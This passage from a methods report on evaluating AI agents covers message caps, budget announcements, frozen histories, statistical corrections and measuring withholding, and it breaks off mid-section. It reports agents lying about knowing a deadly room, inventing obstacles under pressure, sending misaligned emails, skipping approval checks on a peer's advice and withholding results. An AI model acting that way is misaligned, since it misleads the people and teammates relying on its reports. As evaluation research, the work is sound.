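Goyal and Ray also found that cutting long answers short gives nearly the same result as imposing a limit while the model writes. For German, raising the limit from 192 to about 300 tokens increased accuracy by 34.2 percentage points when they scored the beginnings of long stored answers, and by 34.7 when they generated new answers under hard limits. If the model isn't told about a limit, the limit shouldn't change what it writes before reaching it.

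### Capping messages during the test

To cap messages during a test, the evaluator sets the harness to deliver up to *m* messages from each agent and block the rest. If the agent works alone and doesn't know about the cap, its first *m* messages are the ones it would have sent anyway. The capped run then gives the same result as keeping the first *m* messages of an uncapped run, but without a record of what came next. An evaluator who has the resources for the longer run should usually let it continue.

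A cap is more useful when agents write to each other, because it limits how many messages each agent can send the others. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents were more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, so a model that sends many messages without a cap could affect its competitors' records as well as its own. But a cap can't make a model send more messages, so if a model sends three under a cap of 20, the evaluator still has only three to judge.

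Caps can also change behaviour unpredictably. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play several cooperation games with and without limits on the number or length of their messages. In one game, agents repeatedly chose between investing for themselves and investing in a shared pot. The limit made message counts similar across groups running on four different models, which sent between 22 and 68 messages without it and between 16 and 18 with it.

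The limit also changed how much groups cooperated. For groups on Llama-4, the share of investments that went to the pot fell from 61% to zero, while groups on the other three models had hardly cooperated even without the limit. Chen and colleagues also tested agents whose instructions included advice from theories of collaboration. With these agents, the limit reduced the share from 83% to 7% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet but raised it from 57% to 83% for Qwen3.6. Models may therefore rank differently with a limit than without one.

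In another task, one agent described a route on a map so that its partner could draw it. The restriction increased the number of messages in six of eight combinations of model and instructions, possibly because agents split long directions into several short messages. A cap on length alone can thus make message counts less equal, and a cap on the number of messages may encourage agents to put more claims into each.

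### Whether to tell the model about its budget

An agent that knows it may send only seven emails might save them for when it has the most to say, or put everything into long emails. It is unclear whether models do this, and the experiments on announced budgets concern tokens rather than messages.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on repairing faulty programs. The main experiment ran one open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, four times on each of 136 tasks in every condition. The budget allowed roughly two repair attempts. One condition added a sentence stating the budget. As a placebo, another added a sentence of similar length that only described the task as part of a batch of evaluations.

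| Condition | Runs in which the agent fixed the program |
|---|---|
| No effective limit, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Limit, neutral sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit, sentence stating the budget | 57.9% |

Announcing the budget improved results by 4.4 percentage points, but the neutral placebo sentence improved them by 7.2, so the information about the budget added no benefit that Nabi and colleagues could detect. The announced budget did 2.8 points worse than the placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). Under a tighter limit, it did 4.2 points worse (−8.1 to −0.2). That suggests a small loss, though the interval barely excludes zero and isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons in the study.

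Enforcing the limit mattered far more than announcing it, since it lowered the success rate by 20 points.

Goyal and Ray did find an effect of announcing a budget. They told Qwen3-8B that it had 128, 256 or 2,048 tokens, but always allowed it 2,048. When the model reasoned in Thai, it solved 63.2% of problems when told it had 128 tokens and 58.1% when told it had 2,048. Only this one of their four planned tests showed a reliable difference, so the result is evidence that announcing a budget can matter, but not that stating a smaller budget generally helps.

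Message budgets may have a larger effect than token budgets. Nabi and colleagues point out that agents can't estimate their token use reliably but could count their remaining actions exactly. An agent can likewise count its remaining emails and plan around them.

The safest course is to match the conditions of deployment. If the deployed agent will have a message budget and know about it, the test should announce the same budget. Otherwise the evaluator should keep the budget secret. Measuring the effect of the announcement itself requires a comparison with a placebo sentence, since adding any sentence to the prompt may change the model's behavior.

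### Limits on length, time and tokens

Even with equal message budgets, other limits can affect models unequally. The harness in *Four Bridges*, the game in which one agent knows which room is deadly, delivered only the first 256 characters of each message without notifying the sender. It truncated 975 of 9,753 messages (10%).

In ten runs, five each with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as the informed agent, the missing text contained a proposal that another agent take the deadly room. These runs count as luring when judged by what the agent wrote, but as withholding when judged by what the others received. The overall deception rates barely changed, because both categories count as deceptive.

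The limit had a larger effect on how assertive the agents appeared. The researchers classified each agent by whether it proposed a plan for the group and whether it resisted other agents' plans. Reading only the delivered text changed this classification for 136 of 1,568 agents. Of these, 47 were Claude Opus 5, the most verbose model, playing an uninformed agent. Judging it by the delivered text instead of everything it wrote moved it from among the most assertive models to near the middle.

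A fabrication count would have the same problem whenever models put their false claims near the end of long messages. The evaluator should save the text as written, to judge what a model tends to do, and the text as delivered, to judge what its readers saw.

*Four Bridges* also ran in real time. The agents had 70 seconds to talk and choose rooms, and the game didn't wait for slow models. The same time limit therefore gave the models very different numbers of turns, typically 13 per run for GPT-5.6 Terra and four for Grok 4.6. Pausing the simulation until every agent has replied avoids this, if the harness allows it.

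Token limits are a particular problem for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning can use up all the tokens. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested a question-answering system built on Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 1,536 tokens, and 42 of 234 answers came back empty. In an earlier batch at the same limit, between 36% and 50% were empty. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the losses fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

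In *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M3 used all of its 16,384 tokens without answering on 28 of 361 prompts. Eight of those 28 were ordinary requests with a solution. With 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28 but still gave no answer on the other five. Dasu and colleagues counted the empty responses as hallucinations because they are what the user receives. This added about five points to the model's hallucination rate.

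Another model, MiniMax-M2.7, ran out of tokens on ten prompts. Dasu and colleagues had classed nine of those responses as hallucinations, but six of the nine became refusals when they sampled the model again. In those six cases, the token limit had kept the model from giving a correct refusal, and the scoring rule had counted its silence as a hallucination.

An empty message should count as neither a fabrication nor a truthful message. It contains no false statement, but counting it as truthful would let a model improve its rate by running out of tokens. The evaluator should report empty messages in their own column and raise the token limit until they are rare for every model.

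### Requiring a message at every opportunity

Requiring a message produces new evidence about quiet models, which the first three procedures do not. At each opportunity, the harness asks the agent for a message, with an instruction that "nothing to report" is an acceptable reply. The opportunities should follow the same schedule for every model, such as once per simulated day, because models that work in smaller steps would otherwise have to write more often. Every model then has a speaking rate of 1, so its per-message and per-opportunity rates are equal.

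Without the option to report nothing, the test would push agents that have no news into inventing some. But a model can still stay silent by using that option, which lowers its fabrication rate across all messages. Suppose a model sends 100 required messages, 60 of them "nothing to report" and 8 containing fabrications. It fabricated in 8% of all its messages but in 20% of the 40 with content. A table of results should include both rates and the share of messages that reported nothing.

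"Nothing to report" is also a claim, and it can be false. If the log shows that an agent has just discovered a shortage its teammates need to know about, the reply both withholds the news and is a fabrication. In a free-running test, the same agent could have stayed silent without saying anything false. Requiring a message therefore lets a labeller who checks claims against logs see some of the withholding, but it also adds fabrications that would not otherwise have occurred, so these replies need their own label.

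A variant of *Four Bridges* suggests that models can respond very differently when it becomes harder to stay silent. The designers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, but didn't say who. The others then seem to have pressed the informed agent for an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol went from being deceptive in 90% of its runs to none, because it disclosed the room every time. Grok 4.6, which before had mostly stayed silent or gone along with other agents' plans, made false statements in 28 of its 49 runs.

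Across all eight models, runs classed as false statements rose from 1 to 42 out of 392. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information. The same pressure produced disclosure from one quiet model and lies from another. Messages a model is required to send are a poor guide to what it would have said voluntarily, and they don't show whether its silence was honest.

Required messages also change the rest of the run by filling the agents' memories and giving teammates more to read and repeat. One fabrication can appear in every daily report for a month, which makes a model that fabricated once look as bad as one that fabricated something new each day. Labelling the first appearance of each fabrication separately solves that problem.

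The procedure suits jobs with regular reporting, such as a daily update to a manager. It is less suitable for predicting how a model behaves when messages are optional, since some models may then write only when the truth is easy to tell.

### Continuing the same frozen history

In all four procedures so far, each model still creates its own situation. One agent may have received a rejection from a charity and be tempted to misreport it, while another never wrote to the charity. Freezing the history removes this difference:

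1. The evaluator records a run and stops it just before an agent sends a message.
2. The evaluator saves everything that agent can see at that point, including its instructions, memory, tool results and received messages.
3. Each model under comparison receives an identical copy and writes the next message, several times over.
4. Labellers check all the messages against the same saved evidence.
5. The evaluator repeats this with many histories, drawn from different runs and stages.

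Labelling is easier than usual because one list of supported facts applies to every model's message. The procedure can also produce as many messages from a model that rarely sends them as from one that sends many. An evaluator could get 100 emails from o3 by giving it 100 histories, but this would not show whether o3 would have written any of them on its own.

The main distortion is that a model may be given a history it would not have created. Opus 4.1's memory file in the AI Village contained both Heifer International's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof". If Gemini received that file and repeated the claim, the result would show how Gemini handles a contaminated memory, but Gemini might never have let such a claim into its own memory. Conversely, a careless model could stay truthful because it was given a careful model's notes.

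One remedy is to take an equal number of histories from each model's runs and report the results separately by which model wrote the history. If model A fabricates more than model B on every model's histories, the choice of history can't explain the difference. The histories should also stop at different points, such as before the first, sixth and twenty-first email, or the test can miss a model that starts fabricating only after several messages.

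### Placebo messages in SwarmSafe-Delta

Freezing a history also lets researchers change one message while keeping everything else the same. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) used this design to test whether advice from one agent causes another to break rules. The tasks were simulated office jobs, such as handling a payment, in which an action might first need approval or another check.

In the larger version, two specialists and a coordinator worked on a task, and the coordinator wrote a recommendation. Zhu froze everything up to that point and ran a fourth agent, the executor, with either the real recommendation, no message, or a placebo in the same format with no useful content. The executor then chose to check before proceeding, proceed directly, or do nothing.

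Ordinary code applied the chosen action to two versions of the task, one where skipping the check broke a rule and one where it did not. The experiment ran each of 48 tasks five times on each of four models, for a total of 960 matched comparisons.

| What the executor received | Broke a rule in the risky version | Completed the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Real message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo message | 5.0% | 65.9% |
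| No message | 1.0% | 55.9% |

The real message makes a difference of about 20 percentage points compared with no message, but only about 16 compared with the placebo. The other four points came from receiving a message, whatever it contained. The last column also shows that executors without a message were safer partly because they more often failed to do the job.

An evaluator could use the same design to find where a fabrication comes from. They could freeze an AI Village agent's history just before it writes to a charity, then run the agent with Sonnet 4.5's message about Heifer included, removed, or replaced with a neutral note of the same length about a spreadsheet. If the agent mentions an endorsement only after the real message, it is passing on a colleague's claim. If it mentions one in all three conditions, that message isn't the cause.

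However, SwarmSafe-Delta does not compare models fairly, because each model wrote its own coordinator's messages. In a follow-up analysis, coordinators on Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended skipping the check in 240 messages, while those on Qwen3 Next did so in 78 of 240. Compared with a neutral message, the coordinator's actual message raised the violation rate by 31.7 points for Qwen and not at all for Sonnet.

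Sonnet's executors may have been more careful, or they may never have received bad advice. Across all the models, executors broke the rule in 218 of the 219 cases where the coordinator recommended skipping the check. Separating the two explanations would require giving every model the same recommendations, including the bad ones.

A model can act differently when given the same history again. When Zhu reran 192 of the prompts unchanged, the chosen action varied in 14 of them, or 7.3%. Free-text messages can vary far more than a choice among three actions. One message per history is therefore too few to establish how a model responds to that history, though extra messages from the same history don't replace more histories.

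## Correcting for when each model chooses to speak

Two models that send the same number of messages can have different fabrication rates just because they choose to write in different situations. Suppose both fabricate in 2% of their messages about payments when the payment record is on the screen, and in 30% when it isn't. If one model sends 95 of its 100 messages with the record on the screen and the other sends 50 of its 100, their expected fabrication rates are 3.4% and 16%.

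Selective silence can also hide a real difference between models. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, give an example with two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, that may decline to answer. Both classifiers get every easy input right. On hard inputs, A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, but each declines to answer four out of five hard inputs. As a result, 97% of A's answers are right, compared with 93% of B's. If neither could decline, A would get 90% right and B 80%, so declining shrinks the gap from ten points to about three.

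If silences fell at random, the fabrication rate among voluntary messages would be a fair estimate of the overall rate. But silence can hide a model's worse answers, or even its better ones. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that makes an agent decline when, for example, its tool calls keep failing. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor blocked answers to 186 tasks with a checkable solution. In a run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 expected in a random selection of 186 tasks. Some of that gap is variation between runs, but it is a reason to measure the effect of silence rather than assume it always makes a model look better.

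### What to record

To correct for selection, an evaluator has to know the agent's situation at each opportunity to send a message, including the ones where it sent nothing.

| Difference | What to record |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Whether the agent had the facts it would need for a truthful message |
| Checkability of the topic | Whether a tool or log could settle the claim |
| Time in the run | Number of messages sent so far, and the simulated day |
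| Context length | Amount of text in the model's prompt |
| Messages received | Recent messages to the agent, and whether any were false |
| Pressure | Shortages, debts, deadlines and threats |
| Harness | Software version, format for tool calls, and limits |

Difficulty is the hardest of these to record. The emails from Vending-Bench Arena suggest that a message isn't necessarily easy just because the agent had recently looked up the relevant record. Li and colleagues found that 44.1% of claims were false when the agent had made a relevant check immediately beforehand, compared with 29.1% of other claims. Checking a ledger is unlikely to make an agent less accurate; it is more likely that agents checked when their affairs were complicated and mistakes were easy to make. After adjustment for the type of claim and the sender's model, the difference could be due to chance, but there is still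 no sign that checking helped.

### Pressure and the first fabrication

A short message budget can miss fabrication that starts late, and pressure may change when it starts. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had GPT-4o play bank employees whose rules blocked what the customer wanted. A second model played the increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers removed the agent's honest options one at a time, for instance by deleting the billing data from its prompt or forbidding it to retract earlier statements. The agent began to invent obstacles, such as a slow hand-off to a billing module that wasn't in its prompt. The researchers call this constraint-evasive fabrication.

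They ran eight long sessions of 60 turns each, four at each of two pressure levels:

| Pressure | Turn of the first fabrication in each session | Turns with a fabrication, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 25, 27, 32, none | 14 |
| High | 11, 16, 17, none | 71 |

In sessions where fabrication occurred, it began on average at turn 28 under lower pressure and turn 14.7 under high pressure. A ten-turn test would have found no fabrication at either level, and a twenty-turn test would have found it in three of the four high-pressure sessions and in none of the others. If one model writes mostly under high pressure and another mostly under lower pressure, a budget of 20 messages could make the second look honest only because it has not started fabricating yet.

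The averages are shaky because they come from six sessions with one old model, and in a separate session with less pressure, the first fabrication came at turn 12. The researchers had also added instructions to increase the pressure, including permission to give plausible explanations and hints towards fabricating. The customer became more frustrated as the conversation went on, so it is unclear how much of the delay is due to the number of turns and how much to the growing pressure.

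An agent's own earlier fabrications may also affect its later behavior. The agent used the correct billing data when Rodríguez and colleagues inserted it at turn 5, before any fabrication, but ignored it when they inserted it after three or more turns of fabrication. They ran only one trial for each timing, but the emails in Vending-Bench Arena are consistent with their result. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.64 times as high if the sender had recently sent one, apart from any effect of what it had received.

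Pressure needs a specific definition. In the Arena, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run, but falling revenue had no detectable effect. The odds ratio for low stock fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with labels from the two other judges, and neither was clearly different from 1.

Evaluators can't use a standard correction for time either, because fabrication became more common over the ten rounds of Shi's resource-gathering simulation, while misaligned emails became rarer over a year in the Arena. They have to estimate the trend from their own logs.

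### Context length

Agents that read and write a lot have longer prompts, which can make fabrication more likely. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested this with 172 billion tokens of questions, documents and answers. Software generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people, things or details that the documents did not contain, and the fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered anyway.

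Of the 26 open-weight models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at the longer length and 7 fabricated less. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000. These are four models' lowest rates at any temperature setting (temperature controls how random the output is):

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
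| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 tie at the shortest context length and are 59 points apart at the longest, so no single correction factor for length would work for both. GLM 4.7 improves and then gets much worse, so a straight line through its first two points would predict the third badly.

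The experiment used long sets of documents, while an agent's prompt contains its own notes, messages and tool results. Many harnesses also shorten an agent's memory before it gets very long. The effect may therefore differ in size for agents, but an evaluator who compares a talkative agent late in a run with a quiet one should check whether their prompts were similar in length.

### Tool calls and the harness

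The software around a model can affect whether it has the facts when it speaks. Gurram gave 13 agents simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and counted a run as fabricated if the agent reported a result when no tool had returned anything. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% to 42.5%, though the detection rule misses some cases. Across models, the rate had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of runs in which the model made no tool call. Part of that correlation follows from the definition, since a run with a successful tool call couldn't count as fabricated.

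The cause was largely a flaw in the harness. Models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the request, so the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs without a tool call. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format. A ranking from this harness therefore partly reflects how well each model handles one text format.

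Two models with nearly the same overall fabrication rate can behave very differently when they have no real results to report. With another language model as the judge, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated in 14.0% of its 200 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 14.5%. But GPT-4.1-mini fabricated in 28 of its 30 runs without a tool call, and GPT-4o-mini in only 29 of its 120. The overall rates are close because GPT-4.1-mini usually called a tool and so had real results to report.

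Correcting for the missing tool calls would make GPT-4.1-mini look far worse. That would be unfair if the model will run in the same harness, because it did well to call tools more often. Correcting for context length raises a similar problem if a model filled the prompt with its own text, as does correcting for hostile messages if the model provoked them. The model partly caused these conditions, so correcting for them leaves out some of its own behavior.

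An evaluator should always correct for conditions that the test imposed, such as the task, the starting position and the other agents. For conditions that the model helped to create, reporting the rate both with and without the correction is better. The uncorrected rate is the better forecast if the deployed agent will be as free to create those conditions as it was in the test. The corrected rate is more useful if the agent's job will put it in those conditions whatever it does.

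### Four corrections

The simplest correction is to sort the messages into strata by the situation in which they were sent, and compare the models within each stratum. For example, an evaluator might compare only emails about payments that agents sent in the first month while well stocked. This assumes that the messages within a stratum are about equally hard for each model to get right. The assumption fails if the strata are too broad, for example if "low stock" covers both one missing product and an empty machine. But narrower strata may contain too few messages to compare. Seven yes-or-no differences make 128 strata, and one model in Vending-Bench Arena sent only 21 emails, the fewest of any model, so most strata would contain none of its emails.

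Direct standardisation turns the separate results into one figure per model:

standardised rate = Σ (share of situation *s*) × (fabrication rate in situation *s*)

The sum runs over all the situations, and every model gets the same shares. The shares can come from the job the agent will do or, if there is none in particular, from all the models' opportunities combined. For example, standardising Gurram's two models to an equal mix of runs with and without tool calls would give GPT-4.1-mini about 47% and GPT-4o-mini about 12%.

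This method assumes that a model's rate in a situation would stay the same if it wrote in that situation more often. A model that writes about a shortage only when it is sure of the figures would violate that assumption. The standardised rate is also unreliable when a common situation contains only a few of a model's messages, because those few receive heavy weight.

If a model never writes in some situation, its fabrication rate there is undefined, and so is its standardised rate. Leaving that situation out for every model gives a valid comparison on the remaining situations, but not on the whole job. Another option is to calculate the standardised rate twice, once with the missing rate set to 0% and once with it set to 100%. If the situation makes up a tenth of the job, the two results are ten percentage points apart. When two models' ranges overlap, the logs are not enough to determine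 which one would fabricate less.

Regression can handle many differences at once. Li and colleagues used logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of a misaligned email as a sum:

log-odds = model effect + effects of the situation + run effect + sender effect

Emails from the same simulation, or from the same agent in it, tend to resemble each other, and the run and sender effects account for this. Without these effects, 50 emails from one dishonest agent would count as 50 independent pieces of evidence about its model.

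The formula assumes that a situation multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. Roig's results for Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 show how wrong this assumption can be. Adding a separate context-length effect for each model solves this but requires more data. In the version Li and colleagues used, the run and sender effects must also be unrelated to the situations the agents were in. They tested this for received messages and found that it didn't hold, because agents that received more misaligned emails were also more likely to send them in general.

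They corrected for this by comparing each agent only with itself. That works for studying situations but not for comparing models, because each agent runs on one model throughout. The comparison therefore cancels out the model effect along with everything else that stays constant about the agent.

A regression can also hide a gap in the data. If a model never writes when its stock is low, the regression still produces a prediction for that situation by assuming the model would react as the others did. The output does not show that the prediction is based on no messages from that model, so the evaluator should print the number of messages from each model in each situation.

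Weighting by the chance of speaking starts from the silences. If a model writes at one in ten of the opportunities of some kind, each message it sends there gets a weight of 10 and stands for itself and nine silences. With *q* as the chance of writing in the situation a message came from,

weighted rate = (sum of 1/*q* over fabricated messages) / (sum of 1/*q* over all messages)

The result estimates the fabrication rate across all that model's opportunities. Models are comparable only if they had a similar mix of opportunities, so the evaluator may also have to standardise. A single message can dominate the result when *q* is very small, and there is no message to weight when *q* is zero.

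Choe and colleagues recommend combining a prediction with weighting. For each opportunity, let *g* be the predicted chance of fabrication, *W* be 1 if the model wrote and 0 if it didn't, and *Y* be 1 if the message contained a fabrication and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all opportunities of

*g* + (*W*/*q*) × (*Y* − *g*)

The estimate starts with a prediction for every opportunity, then uses the messages the model did send to correct the prediction's errors. Statisticians call it doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either *g* or *q* is right.

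Choe and colleagues tested the three approaches on simulated classifiers, using 95% confidence intervals, which should miss the true value 5% of the time. When they estimated *g* and *q* with a flexible method, the intervals missed it 64% of the time using prediction alone, 14% using weighting alone, and 5% using the combination. When they used simple linear models, which fitted neither quantity, the combination missed every time, so it doesn't protect an evaluator who describes the situations badly.

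All four corrections also assume that the evaluator has recorded every factor that affects both whether a model writes and whether it tells the truth. An ordinary classifier tested on fresh data meets this assumption automatically, because it can't see the correct answer when it decides whether to decline. With an agent, though, the same reasoning may determine both whether it writes and what it writes. Given the same prompt twice, an agent might notice a charity's rejection the first time and send nothing, then overlook the rejection the second time and announce an endorsement. Even a complete description of the situation would not distinguish these two cases.

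### Unsent messages have no fabrication rate

An unsent email was never true or false, so it differs from missing data. A missing value exists but nobody recorded it, as when the harness loses an email that an agent sent.

Medical researchers face the same problem, which they call truncation by death, when trial patients die before their quality of life is measured. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trial of two radiotherapy schedules for 686 people with advanced cancer. At eight weeks, 171 patients were alive but had no recorded score, and another 267 had died, so no score existed for them.

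Comparing only survivors can mislead, because whatever helps patients survive may also affect the outcome. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* gives the example of age, since younger patients may both live longer and feel better. Similarly, an agent that has the facts may be more likely both to write and to be truthful. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, note that scores recorded while patients were alive can differ between two treatments purely because survival differs, even if neither treatment directly affects quality of life. Two models' per-message rates can likewise differ purely because of when the models write.

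Pham and colleagues describe four ways of dealing with deaths, each of which answers a different question. All four have a counterpart for silence:

| Strategy | What it measures in a trial | Counterpart for agents | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Quality of life if nobody had died | Fabrication rate if the model had written every time | Depends on how one makes the model write |
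| Composite | Quality of life with a set score, such as 0, for the dead | Rate with silence counted as truthful or as deceptive | Depends on the value given to silence |
| While alive | Quality of life before death | Rate among messages sent | Compares different situations |
| Principal stratum | Quality of life among people who would survive either treatment | Rate at moments when every model would write | May cover few moments, and mostly easy ones |

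Researchers who test agents already use some of these, often without naming them. Fabrications per opportunity, for example, is a composite measure that counts silence as harmless. *Trilemma* (2026), a test of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, gives a separate label to agents that send no message about a staffing decision and doesn't judge them further. A deception rate among the remaining agents would describe only those that spoke.

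*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception under pressure, reports results in a format that would also work well for silence. It gives the deception rate among cases its judge could decide, alongside the share of attempts the judge could decide, so it never counts undecided cases as honest.

*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, advises choosing the question first and then the design and statistics that answer it. It makes sense to follow the same order here, because an evaluator who tries several ways of handling silence and then picks one has changed the question to suit the results.

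The principal stratum is more practical for models than for patients. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang note that doctors can't tell which patients would have survived either treatment, and that this group is often healthier than average. Doctors can't go back and give a patient who died the other treatment, but an evaluator can give several models the same frozen history. The evaluator can run each model 20 times from each history, leaving it free to send nothing, and count how often it writes. The evaluator can then compare the models' voluntary messages at the histories where every model nearly always writes. The repeated runs also provide the probabilities of speaking needed for weighting.

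That comparison leaves out the moments when only the more talkative model writes. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang suggest reporting separately on the time patients would live through under both treatments and the extra time that one treatment gives them. For agents, the second figure would be the fabrication rate of the talkative model's extra messages. The quieter model may be omitting useful information if that rate is 3%, but its silence seems justified if the rate is 40%.

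### Whether to report the voluntary or the forced rate

Requiring a model to write gives the hypothetical strategy a definite meaning. Pham and colleagues doubt that "if the patient had not died" is a clear condition in a cancer trial, because nobody can say how the death would have been avoided. An evaluator who requires a model to write can quote the exact instruction used, but the result then applies only under that instruction.

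The main argument for the voluntary rate is that it describes what people will receive from an agent that may keep quiet. Knowing when to say nothing is also part of being honest, and a model gets no credit for it in a forced test. Rodríguez and colleagues found no constraint-evasive fabrications in 360 turns when their agent had honest alternatives. It suggested another department, revealed data or admitted to being an AI instead. After the researchers removed those options, it fabricated in 71 of 240 turns.

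On the other hand, many agents will have to speak even when they have nothing reliable to say. Choe and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose software passes difficult scans to a radiologist. If the radiologist can't interpret a scan either, the hospital may need the software's answer after all, so the withheld answers matter. An agent that must reply to every customer is in a similar position. Forced rates are also easier to compare, because a model can't improve its result by writing only at easier moments.

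Choe and colleagues show that a score can mislead if it rewards silence when the unsent answer would have been wrong. They apply an older score of this kind to the two classifiers described above. B scores 0.72 and A scores 0.66, although A is at least as accurate on every kind of input and both decline equally often. B scores higher because more of the answers it withheld were wrong.

The voluntary rate is the better main figure when the deployed agent will be free to stay silent, and the forced rate is better when it won't. If the evaluator has no particular job in mind, the main figure should be the voluntary rate, with the forced rate given separately alongside the instruction that produced it. A model with a voluntary rate of 2% and a forced rate of 25% is safe only while it can stay silent, whereas one with rates of 5% and 6% could be used where reports are compulsory and behave much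 as before. Averaging the two rates would hide that difference.

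## Measuring what silence leaves out

Fabrication rates describe the messages an agent writes, whether freely or under instruction. They don't measure what its colleagues missed because the agent kept quiet.

Suppose three agents in the AI Village had sent nothing about Heifer International while their colleagues went on advertising its endorsement. The first had never heard from the charity, so it had nothing to add. The second had seen a garbled reply that might have been a refusal, and held back because it wasn't sure. The third had read the refusal and kept it to itself. All three would have the same empty message log and no fabrications, but only the third withheld something its colleagues needed. (The second could have mentioned its doubts, so its silence isn't beyond criticism either.)

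### Planting facts and questioning a copy of the agent

To tell these silences apart, an evaluator has to know what each agent knew. The easiest way is to plant facts before the run, in an email or a ledger that only one agent can see, and to write down who needs each fact and by when. The logs then show whether the agent opened the document and whether it passed the fact on:

withholding rate = needed facts the agent read but did not pass on / needed facts the agent read

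An agent that never opens its email can't withhold anything by this measure, so the number of facts each agent read should be reported with the rate.

Planted facts can also separate caution from general reticence if the evidence for them varies. Suppose the evaluator plants 20 facts in clear records and 20 in records that contradict each other, and two models each omit 20 of the 40. A model that omits 2 clear facts and 18 doubtful ones is being cautious, while one that omits 10 of each is leaving facts out regardless of how strong the evidence is.

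An agent may have opened a document without noticing what mattered in it. To check, the evaluator can save the agent's state at the moment it stayed silent, question a copy in private, and discard the answers so they can't affect the run. The first question should be open, such as "What has happened that your colleagues should know about?" If the copy brings up Heifer's refusal unprompted, the original agent probably knew about it and could see why it mattered. If the copy mentions the refusal only when asked whether Heifer replied, the original may have overlooked it. Answers that vary between attempts suggest uncertainty.

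When questioned, the copy may consult a document that the original ignored, so this method will tend to overstate what the agent knew. Reading an agent's private plans has a similar weakness. In the resource-gathering simulation, for example, the prompt invited agents to list what they would keep private. None of the experiments below questioned copies of agents; they relied on logs, message audits and written reasoning.

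### What unreported results cost a team

Planted facts show how much an agent leaves out, but not how much the omissions matter. To measure their effect, the evaluator can rerun the same team with software that shares everything automatically. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with teams of 40 agents in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*.

Each team searched for a hidden combination of settings. One task was an artificial puzzle, another was to find the inputs that make part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system fail, and a third was to work out which of 16 possible terms belong in the equation of a simulated physical system. In every round, each agent could test one guess and send the result to a fixed number of contacts. An agent that receives a result ruling out a setting can drop every guess that contains that setting.

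In the automatic condition, software sent the true result of every test to all of an agent's contacts. In the free condition, agents chose whom to write to and what to report, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to withhold results or misreport them. These are the figures for free communication when the prompt asked agents to maximise the team's performance:

| Model | Positive results passed on | Negative results passed on | Results misreported | Sent nothing |
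|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1% | 51.5% | 0.81% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.8% | 36.1% | 0.98% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 80.3% | 72.5% | 0.09% | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.0% | 84.3% | 0.00% | 5.7% |

Zheng and colleagues also ran a version in which agents pursued their own performance. Across both versions, the Qwen models shared 49% to 66% of positive results and the GPT models shared 75% to 84%. For negative results, the ranges were 35% to 53% for the Qwen models and 69% to 84% for the GPT models.

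Comparing only fabrications would have shown little difference between the models, because none misreported more than 1.2% of results. The speaking rate isn't a good substitute either. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.4 nano were silent at similar rates, yet the share of negative results that Qwen3.5-4B reported was 21 percentage points lower.

Selfishness doesn't seem to be the reason, since changing the goal from the team's performance to the agent's own moved each model's disclosure rates by less than five points. The permission to withhold may have lowered all the rates, though, and the contacts may have already known some of the unreported results. The share of results that agents didn't report is therefore an upper limit on withholding.

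To measure the cost, Zheng and colleagues estimated how many contacts each agent needed before the team's wrong guesses began to die out. Wrong guesses multiply because every guess that survives a round branches into two longer ones. If *q* is the chance that one contact's result eliminates a given wrong guess, and each agent has *d* contacts, the number of wrong guesses changes each round by a factor of roughly

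2 × (1 − *q*)^*d*

The search succeeds when this factor stays below 1. If *q* is 10%, the search needs seven contacts. If the contacts report only half their results, *q* falls to 5% and it needs fourteen.

The measured numbers of contacts, again with the team goal, were:

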